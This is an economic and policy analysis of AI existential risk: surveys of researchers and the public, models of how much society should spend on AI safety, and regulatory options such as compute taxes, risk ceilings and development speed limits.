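The natural way to test for this selection is to ask insiders and outsiders the same question. But the best-known surveys mostly cover AI researchers in general, and their questions differ from those in public polls. The figures below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), from Alexander, and from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which cites a Yahoo News/YouGov poll.

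| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Probability of the same outcome | Over half said at least 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Nearly the same as in 2023 | Mean 50.5% |
| 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |

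Hubinger's 10 percent is at least as high as the typical researcher's answer. It also covers only a decade, while the 2023 question set no deadline, so it is more alarming than a direct comparison suggests. On these numbers, the lab employees who have spoken out are no more optimistic than other researchers. The public may be more worried than either group, but this is hard to judge because "somewhat likely" could mean 20 percent to one person and 60 percent to another.

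The Harvard audience gave answers about three times as high on average as the researchers. The event's organizers attributed this largely to who chose to attend, which is a reason for caution about every other row. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the full 2023 survey, 2,778 responded, or about 14 percent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused, objecting that many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If skeptics refused more often than worried researchers did, the survey overstates researchers' concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to such criticisms, says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

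*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, gives a different impression. It asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and concluded that it wasn't existential risk. But a researcher can worry most about disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. In the same survey, 4 in 10 respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent said it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favor speed and to see more benefits than risks. That fits selection by optimism about benefits better than selection by low estimates of risk.

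In five 2026 polls, 55 to 77 percent of Americans said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). These polls do not measure the perceived risk of extinction, since a person may want slower progress to protect jobs.

Outsiders may also know less than insiders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders had slightly overestimated the speed of progress, while outside experts and especially superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it. If an outsider gives a low risk estimate because they expect slow progress, it would be a mistake to treat an insider's higher estimate as the biased one. However, insiders who forecast progress well may still misjudge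 safety.

A better study would ask people the same questions when they apply to a frontier lab, every year they work there, and after they leave. It would also follow people who turned down job offers, as a comparison group, because they are about as well informed as those who accepted. This would separate selection from persuasion, which matters because people's beliefs can change to suit their work. Bengio admits that he minimized colleagues' warnings for years so he could keep doing research he loved, and Zarkesh noticed the full extent of a similar bias only after leaving.

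Respondents in the study should also estimate the risk of catastrophe if their own company builds superintelligence first, and the risk if its main rival does. If the staff of every company rated their own as safer, some of them would have to be wrong, whatever the true risk. The answers would need to be anonymous and the samples fairly large. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, reliably detecting a five-point difference between averages takes about 340 people in each group. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, including some from frontier labs. The interviews help explain the researchers' reasons, but the sample is too small for this comparison. A handful of executives, board members and large investors make the launch decisions, so their answers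 matter more than the average employee's.

### Whether worried staff should leave

In October 2026 Bengio asked researchers who truly prioritize safety to leave frontier companies. He grants that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. One objection is that the people who remain will be the ones who worry least. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR, says many safety researchers feel caught between stopping, which may let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm.

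When worried employees leave a lab, its average opinion probably changes little at first. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent and the other 700 put it at 5 percent, for an average of 12.5 percent. If 100 of the worried employees leave and are replaced by people who put it at 5 percent, the average falls to 10 percent. But if one of the 100 had the authority to delay a launch, that departure could matter more than the other 99.

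It also matters where cautious people go when they leave a developer. According to Alexander, Amodei led a pro-safety faction at OpenAI that usually lost arguments with a business faction around Greg Brockman. Amodei and several colleagues then left and founded Anthropic. This took cautious people out of one developer and created another, which Zarkesh now believes has significantly accelerated the race. Someone who moves to METR, or to LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build safer AI, doesn't add a competitor in the same way.

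Leaving can also inform the public. Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views within about a day, and it prompted Hubinger and Marks to state publicly what they believed. A worried employee who stays quiet doesn't inform the public this way, though one who stays and speaks out, as Hubinger did, may do so without giving up the job. The replacement problem is mildest when the company fills the job with another worried safety researcher, but fewer such people would apply if Bengio's appeal succeeded.

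## How much safety spending the models justify

In a 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much income a society should give up to make it safer. Jones counts only people alive today and treats extinction as a single danger that arrives after about ten years.

### Three numbers that set the budget

The planner keeps spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

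s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones deliberately assumes a low effectiveness of 0.01 and a low risk of 1 percent. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones reads as a case for spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

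The full model adds diminishing returns. The risk left after spending is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^G]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction that money can remove, G is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. With γ at 2, the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years and lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

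| Case | Spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
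| Some weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. The planner spent at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and nothing in 33 percent.

The planner should spend nothing on safety when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of it, either because the risk is tiny or because spending does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate condition for this is ξ × T × W < 1, where ξ is the effectiveness of spending, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is about 0.6, so the product is about 3 and the planner spends a lot. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be about 0.6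 and the planner would spend nothing.

### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

The T in that condition looks like a mistake. Eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years' GDP. Spending a year's GDP eliminates half of it, so the benefit is about 0.3 years' GDP. Spreading that spending over ten years doesn't multiply the benefit by ten. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

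A check in dollars supports the same conclusion. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it each year for a decade comes to $134,000 per person. The program lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life.

When the model includes the cost of every year's spending, the first dollar in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5 to 4.9 percent. By a rough calculation, about 85 percent of the simulations would also give zero. The short calculation has the same problem, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, to be spent once. That is about $1,000 per person, or $34 billion a year for the whole country if spread over a decade.

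The corrected model still supports large budgets if the danger is greater. The planner spends 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Those two risk levels were the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so someone who trusts the survey can still accept the paper's conclusion, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent needs better evidence that the spending would reduce it.

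The price of risk is still $34 trillion per percentage point. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost $2.9 trillion, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points.

### A cost-benefit case with better odds

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion on AI safety lowers the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much.

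They then apply the method that US agencies use for road safety. A cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With their preferred assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

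Shulman and Thornley want an argument that voters could accept. Giving overwhelming weight to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and a government that demanded those sacrifices would lose voters' support.

The weakest assumption is again the package's effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which is plausible but unmeasured. The package is also of little use for judging AI spending in particular, since at most $10 billion of its cost is for AI and most of the cost is for pandemics.

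### What firms, charities and governments spend

Measuring how far safety spending falls short of a planner's budget requires figures for actual spending, and these are patchy. Anthropic has published the clearest figure of any firm. Safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic says this share understates its total safety effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

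Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that went to research, 6 percent would be under $600 million a quarter. For 2025, Epoch AI puts spending on training models at $4.1 billion, and 6 percent of that would be about $250 million for the year.

OpenAI says new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring catches bad behavior in systems that already exist, so this number isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

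Charities' spending is easier to count. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for AI safety in 2025 and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving alone would spend as much in 2026 as Shulman and Thornley's package allows for AI in an average year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists ten other funders. Its figures add up to roughly $500 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some are guesses and some are counted twice.

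Government spending is the hardest to estimate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding, finds that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and programs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports $20.4 billion in US federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, but that total covers AI of every kind and doesn't show how much went to safety.

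Suppose total spending on AI safety this year is $10 billion, which may be an overestimate. That is 0.03 percent of US GDP. Counting only American lives, it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 340,000. The next $10 billion would have to lower the risk by the same amount, which seems likely if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent. The case for spending several times as much is therefore strong, but whether to spend 1 percent of GDP, thirty times as much, depends on how quickly the returns fall.

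### Asteroids, Covid and the supply of researchers

Jones defends the large numbers by pointing to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari replies that the pandemic's deaths and costs were well defined, whereas it is unclear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. The comparison may also point to a lower value of life. A loss of 4 percent of GDP is $3,400 per person, so if it prevented as many deaths as occurred, the country paid about $1.1 million per life.

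In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) prefers to compare AI with asteroids rather than the pandemic. Asteroids can also kill everyone, and no country can keep the protection to itself, whereas people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on deflecting asteroids and halved an annual risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at around $750,000 each. Gans, who attended the conference where she presented this, reports the same figure.

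At $750,000 a life, the corrected version of Jones's model would justify far less safety spending. But low spending on asteroid defense is weak evidence that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9 percent of Americans opposed asteroid defense by NASA, and suggests that the public may be unable to judge small probabilities. Countries can also leave asteroid defense to others, and most outside the United States and Europe do. If the United States spends as though each American life were worth $750,000 because it hopes someone else will pay, its asteroid budget is an example of underspending and can't be evidence that countries spend enough.

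Money may also be able to buy only so much research. Coefficient Giving says its staff time is its main constraint and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. One percent of US GDP is $290 billion a year, about what private investors put into all American AI in 2025. At $1 million for each researcher and their computers, that would pay for 290,000 people. A budget that rose gradually would give the field time to train them.

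Money might instead be spent on slowing AI down. Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's progress dramatically. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast AI develops. If so, much of the loss from safety measures is AI benefits that come late or never, and a research budget doesn't include that loss.

### Why awareness of the danger may not help

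*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people may spend less on safety when they believe the risk of extinction is high. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it, and births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. In a stable population with no other source of impatience, the discount rate therefore equals the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 1 percent, a benefit 30 years away counts for 74 percent of its value, and if it is 5 percent, for 21 percent. A higher risk thus makes investments whose benefits come later less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction.

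In Jones's model, by contrast, a higher risk justifies more spending, because the danger comes only once and survivors are then safe. If the danger returns every year, a person saved this year may die in the next catastrophe. With a discount rate of 1 percent, cutting a permanent hazard by 0.1 points a year is worth about nine times as much when the hazard starts at 1 percent as when it starts at 5 percent. The paradox is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to remain dangerous forever. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will work, since they can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Advocates of safety spending might then do better to show that the research works than to argue that the risk is even higher.

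### Who should pay

Charging developers for the risk they create funds safety research and gives them a reason to hold back. There is also a case for funding the research from general taxes, since taxpayers in every country would benefit from lower risk. But developers would then still not pay for the risk that remains, so they would have no more reason than before to hold back.

Charities have filled part of the gap because they can move faster than governments. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says that government institutes have struggled to keep staff and that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. The article cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets, enough for about $40 billion a year across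 all causes. Much of that money would come from people who got rich by building AI, who may understand the danger unusually well but could be reluctant to fund work that threatens the companies' value.

### Writing a mandate that companies can't relabel

A government could require each developer to spend a minimum share of its revenue, its research budget or its computing power on safety. Revenue is the easiest to audit, but a company that kept its strongest models for internal use would earn nothing from them directly and would have to spend little on safety. A share of the research budget would cover salaries as well as chips, though the company's accountants would decide what counts as research. A share of computing power is closest to what drives AI progress, but it would not count safety work that needs people more than chips.

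The source of the extra computing power matters too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers then wait longer for better AI. If the finished AI would be valuable enough to them, they lose less by giving up some service now. In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within a percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. The regulator in this model controls the whole split between customers, capability research and safety research. If the regulator only set a minimum for safety, labs could respond by speeding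 up, as they do in Gan's model of racing.

The most obvious way to cheat is to relabel existing work as safety work. Suppose a company devotes 6 percent of its research computing to safety and a law requires 25. The company could make up the other 19 points by counting work it already does, such as training a coding agent to follow instructions more reliably, which makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. If the law counted monitoring toward the requirement, OpenAI might already be close to complying without any new research.

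*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capability work even if it also improves safety. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify the jobs with the help of AI, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not classified as capability work. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to face real legal liability for false reports, but they still list misclassified work and computing done outside the company as loopholes.

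They think that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capability research takes 64 percent of computing power and other research takes 4 percent. If the error is a share of all computing power, an auditor could measure capability research well but miss the other research entirely. A ceiling on capability research would then be much easier to enforce than a minimum for safety.

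## Taxes on compute, limits on speed and ceilings on risk

A rule about safety spending still lets a developer take whatever risk remains. The standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges for the harm itself.

### The price of one chance in a million

Suppose a company is considering a step, such as training a stronger model, that adds a probability Δp of human extinction. The company counts only its own expected loss, Δp × E, where E is what the company is worth. The planner also counts the loss to everyone else, H. To make the company count the same loss as the planner, the government charges

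tax = Δp × H

H is $3,400 trillion if we count only 340 million Americans and value each life at $10 million. The tax on a step that adds one in a million to the chance of extinction would therefore be $3.4 billion, more than four-fifths of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training models in 2025. Without the tax, a company worth $1 trillion would count only its own expected loss of $1 million from that step.

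The tax amounts to a ban on all but small risks, because one percentage point of risk would cost $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. The $1 trillion company with a $3 trillion prize would accept a risk of only about 0.09 percent, down from 75 percent without the tax. Its limit would be far below the 4.9 percent that Jones's planner would accept at γ = 2, because under the tax the company pays for all the harm but keeps only 1.3 percent of the gains.

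A lower rate of just under $60 million per millionth of risk would bring the company's cutoff to 4.9 percent. But the company would then gain only about a fiftieth of what Americans gain from each reduction in risk, so it would spend too little on precautions. To correct both the cutoff and the spending on precautions, the government would have to charge the full $3.4 billion and also pay the company for the benefits that a success brings to others.

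Nobody could collect the tax after an extinction, so the company has to pay before it takes the step, and the tax has to be based on a forecast of the risk. If one assessor thinks a training run adds 1 in 10 million to the chance of extinction and another thinks 1 in 100,000, the first would set the tax at $340 million and the second at $34 billion.

There is no accepted way to settle such a disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed and finds that it describes its override of state laws in much more detail than its measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Most of what the system would need to work has not been built yet.

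### Taxing chips and tokens

Governments can measure computing power much more easily than risk. Jones ended a July 2025 lecture by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would be easy to collect, but it would raise the cost of medical research, customer service and safety research.

A tax on compute might not slow the race much either. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, a tax that doubled the price of compute would cost the company about $3 billion more a month. In Gan's model of three racing labs, waiting a month costs a lab $55 billion.

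Whether dearer computing power makes AI safer depends on how labs cut back. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of a safe outcome = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

A and B are constants. α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If identical labs double both kinds of compute, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if θ is above α/β, the condition under which scaling up both kinds of compute makes AI more dangerous.

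Suppose α and β are both one half and a tax leads labs to cut both their safety and performance compute by three quarters, which halves performance. A lab's chance of being safe would rise from 75 to 81 percent if θ is 1.5, but fall to 68 percent if θ is 0.5, because the lost safety research would then reduce safety more than the lower performance increased it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

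A government could instead charge labs different prices, but a modest subsidy can backfire. When safety and performance conflict strongly, helping the weaker lab narrows the gap between the labs and pushes both to cut corners. Helping the stronger lab does less damage, and helping neither can be best. A lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival can also be the wrong one to help. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one lab makes the outcome almost certainly safe, because its rivals can no longer compete, which lets it be careful. They reached these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers and don't have general proofs.

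Exempting smaller companies from a tax works like a subsidy to them. If it helps them catch up with the leaders, it could make the race more dangerous.

The AI taxes under discussion in 2026 mostly have aims other than reducing catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on computer equipment, exported chips, data centers and tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Their stated purposes include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and limiting companies' power. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a token tax that would pay for housing, infrastructure and care work. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would use taxes on tech companies to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

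Kelly's bill also shows how hard it is to choose a unit. It puts a price on "computational processing" but, as Leahey (2026) points out, defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data. A small program and a frontier model can process the same 10 kilobytes while using very different amounts of computation and posing very different levels of danger.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer a tax on tokens to one on computing operations because they think it would discourage innovation less. They want to tax only final sales to consumers, with cloud companies checking the token counts. This suits their aim of protecting government revenue if AI replaces workers, but it exempts uses that matter for catastrophic risk. A lab that kept its strongest model for internal research would pay no tax on it, and the tax might even encourage the lab to move compute from customers to research.

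### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A tax fixes what an action costs and lets companies decide how much of it to do, while a limit fixes the amount and lets the cost vary. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better if the government doesn't know companies' costs.

In the earlier coal plant example, removing the first ton of soot costs $100, the second $200 and so on. Suppose the government knows only that the true cost is equally likely to be $200 a ton higher or lower. A tax of $1,000 a ton leads the owner to remove 12 tons if costs are low and 8 if they are high. If every ton does $1,000 of harm, both amounts are right, and a rule that always requires ten tons is $200 worse on average than the tax.

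Now suppose the harm from each ton depends on how much soot is left. Removing the ninth ton prevents $1,300 of harm, the tenth $1,000 and the eleventh $700. The wide swings in how much the owner removes under the tax are now costly, and the ten-ton rule is $400 better on average. In general, a limit is better than a tax when the benefit of another unit changes faster than its cost.

For extinction, this argument favors a tax if the government can measure risk, because each extra millionth of probability adds the same $3.4 billion of expected harm. But a regulator may be able to observe only compute or the pace of development, and expected harm does not rise evenly with those. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If real AI development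 is like that, a small mistake about pace could greatly increase the expected harm, which favors a limit.

Gan argues that a cap on hazard fixes the danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while a fixed allocation of compute fixes the dates but leaves the danger uncertain. In both cases, the main unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### A ceiling and a deadline

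Gan studies a regulator that commits to two limits. The first is a ceiling of 0.0492 on the combined monthly hazard from three companies, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. The second is a deadline that requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a foreign rival would need to catch up.

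The two promises conflict if safety research is too slow. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The hazard would have to be halved about 5.8 times to get under the ceiling. At the research productivity that Gan assumes, a lab that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, 30 months isn't enough under any rule.

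Gan then finds a policy that does keep them, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capabilities. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly a year late. Because compute quadruples in a year, the capabilities research that would have taken 50 percent of the lab's compute now takes 12.5 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research.

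| Lowest research productivity the regulator can't rule out (Gan's estimate = 100%) | Can it keep both promises? | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57 to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of learning | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 8% | 4.1% |

The risk at full speed in this scenario is 75 percent. At 69 percent productivity, customers get no service until month 30, but full service then resumes, which limits their loss to 13 percent of five years' services. Even if AI services were as large as the whole US economy, that loss would be about $19 trillion. At Jones's price of life, a loss of that size would be worth accepting to reduce the risk by a little over half a percentage point.

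The ceiling still allows a high cumulative risk. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower chance because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A limit on total hazard over the period would control the risk more directly.

As in Gan's racing model, the weakest assumption is that early safety research keeps its value. If half of that knowledge became useless, learn-then-replay would require safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes, and a later pause might be better. In a version where half the knowledge is lost and research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, a 12-month pause lowers the risk to 30 percent if it begins at the start, and to 27 percent if it begins just after month 9, the best time. But a lab that waits may exceed the ceiling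 before it starts to learn.

A ceiling also has the Pigouvian tax's measurement problem, because someone has to estimate the hazard each month. Learn-then-replay mostly avoids this, since inspectors would only have to check how the lab used its compute. The regulator would still need to know in advance how dangerous the models will be and how productive safety research is in the worst case. Gan's numbers for both are based on the same guesses as the racing model.

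### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A developer usually knows more about its technology than the regulator does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what rule works best when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is dangerous if the technology is harmful and nobody can reverse the scaling. They also learn by waiting, which delays the benefits.

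One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose itself, given what is publicly known. The developer pays nothing below the cap and can't go above it, and the regulator changes future caps as evidence arrives.

This cap gives society the best outcome that can be guaranteed whatever the developer learns. In the worst case, the developer knows no more than the regulator, and no rule can beat the regulator's own choice. If the developer knows more, it may stop below the cap. Suppose the cap allows ten times today's compute and the developer stops at three times because its tests look bad. The developer gains more from success than society does, or loses less from failure, so evidence bad enough to make the developer stop is bad enough for society to want it to stop.

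Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the rules with this guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never want to replace halfway through. That is useful in AI, where companies might otherwise rush or stall to influence the next rule. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that speed limits beat taxes on average. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to keep up with rivals. The regulator still has to set the cap based on its own view of the danger.

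### Amodei's waiting period

The most detailed current proposal for a speed limit comes from Anthropic, which would be subject to it. In November 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. The proposal builds on a June essay in which he asked for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

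Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen over time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. As in Gan's racing model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

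By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, the takeoff would last about 21.5 months instead of 18 if the legal wait meant that labs always had to use research models at least 90 days old. But the risk would stay at about 75 percent if the labs did no more safety research than before. Most of the extra time would come near the end, when running the existing models is already very dangerous, and the added risk from running them would cancel the benefit of the extra learning.

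This calculation leaves out the possibility that evaluators might find a serious problem and stop the next step, which is the best reason for a wait. A wait is therefore worth much more if someone has the power to extend it. Requiring companies to use the time and the freed compute for safety work would also help.

Congress has other bills to consider, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as a frontier safety bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated for months. Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

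### Incumbents and foreign rivals

One reason for the suspicion is that the rules might protect the companies that ask for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A rule that slows everyone equally could preserve its lead. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, but doesn't conclude that companies should be left alone.

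David Sacks objects to a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He thinks this threshold would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The arithmetic supports his prediction, since a startup at one sixty-fourth of the threshold would reach it in three years if its training compute doubled every six months, as the industry's has. Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would avoid this problem, but the bill would then stop covering models that had been dangerous enough to regulate a few years earlier.

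Protecting incumbents doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, since a wide lead can let the leader be careful, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. The objection is therefore stronger as an argument about who profits than about safety.

The other main objection is that American rules would let a foreign rival, most likely China, take the lead. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would combine pacing with export controls and safety talks with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A 90-day wait that delayed American labs by three and a half months would use up most of a four-month lead, but less than half of an eight-month lead.

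A shorter lead also makes Gan's two promises harder to keep. If American labs could delay by at most six months instead of 12, learn-then-replay would work only if safety research were at least 91 percent as productive as Gan assumes, up from 69 percent. Below 72 percent, no rule would work. An agreement that also slowed the rival would extend the deadline, as would anything else that lengthened the American lead, such as effective export controls on chips.
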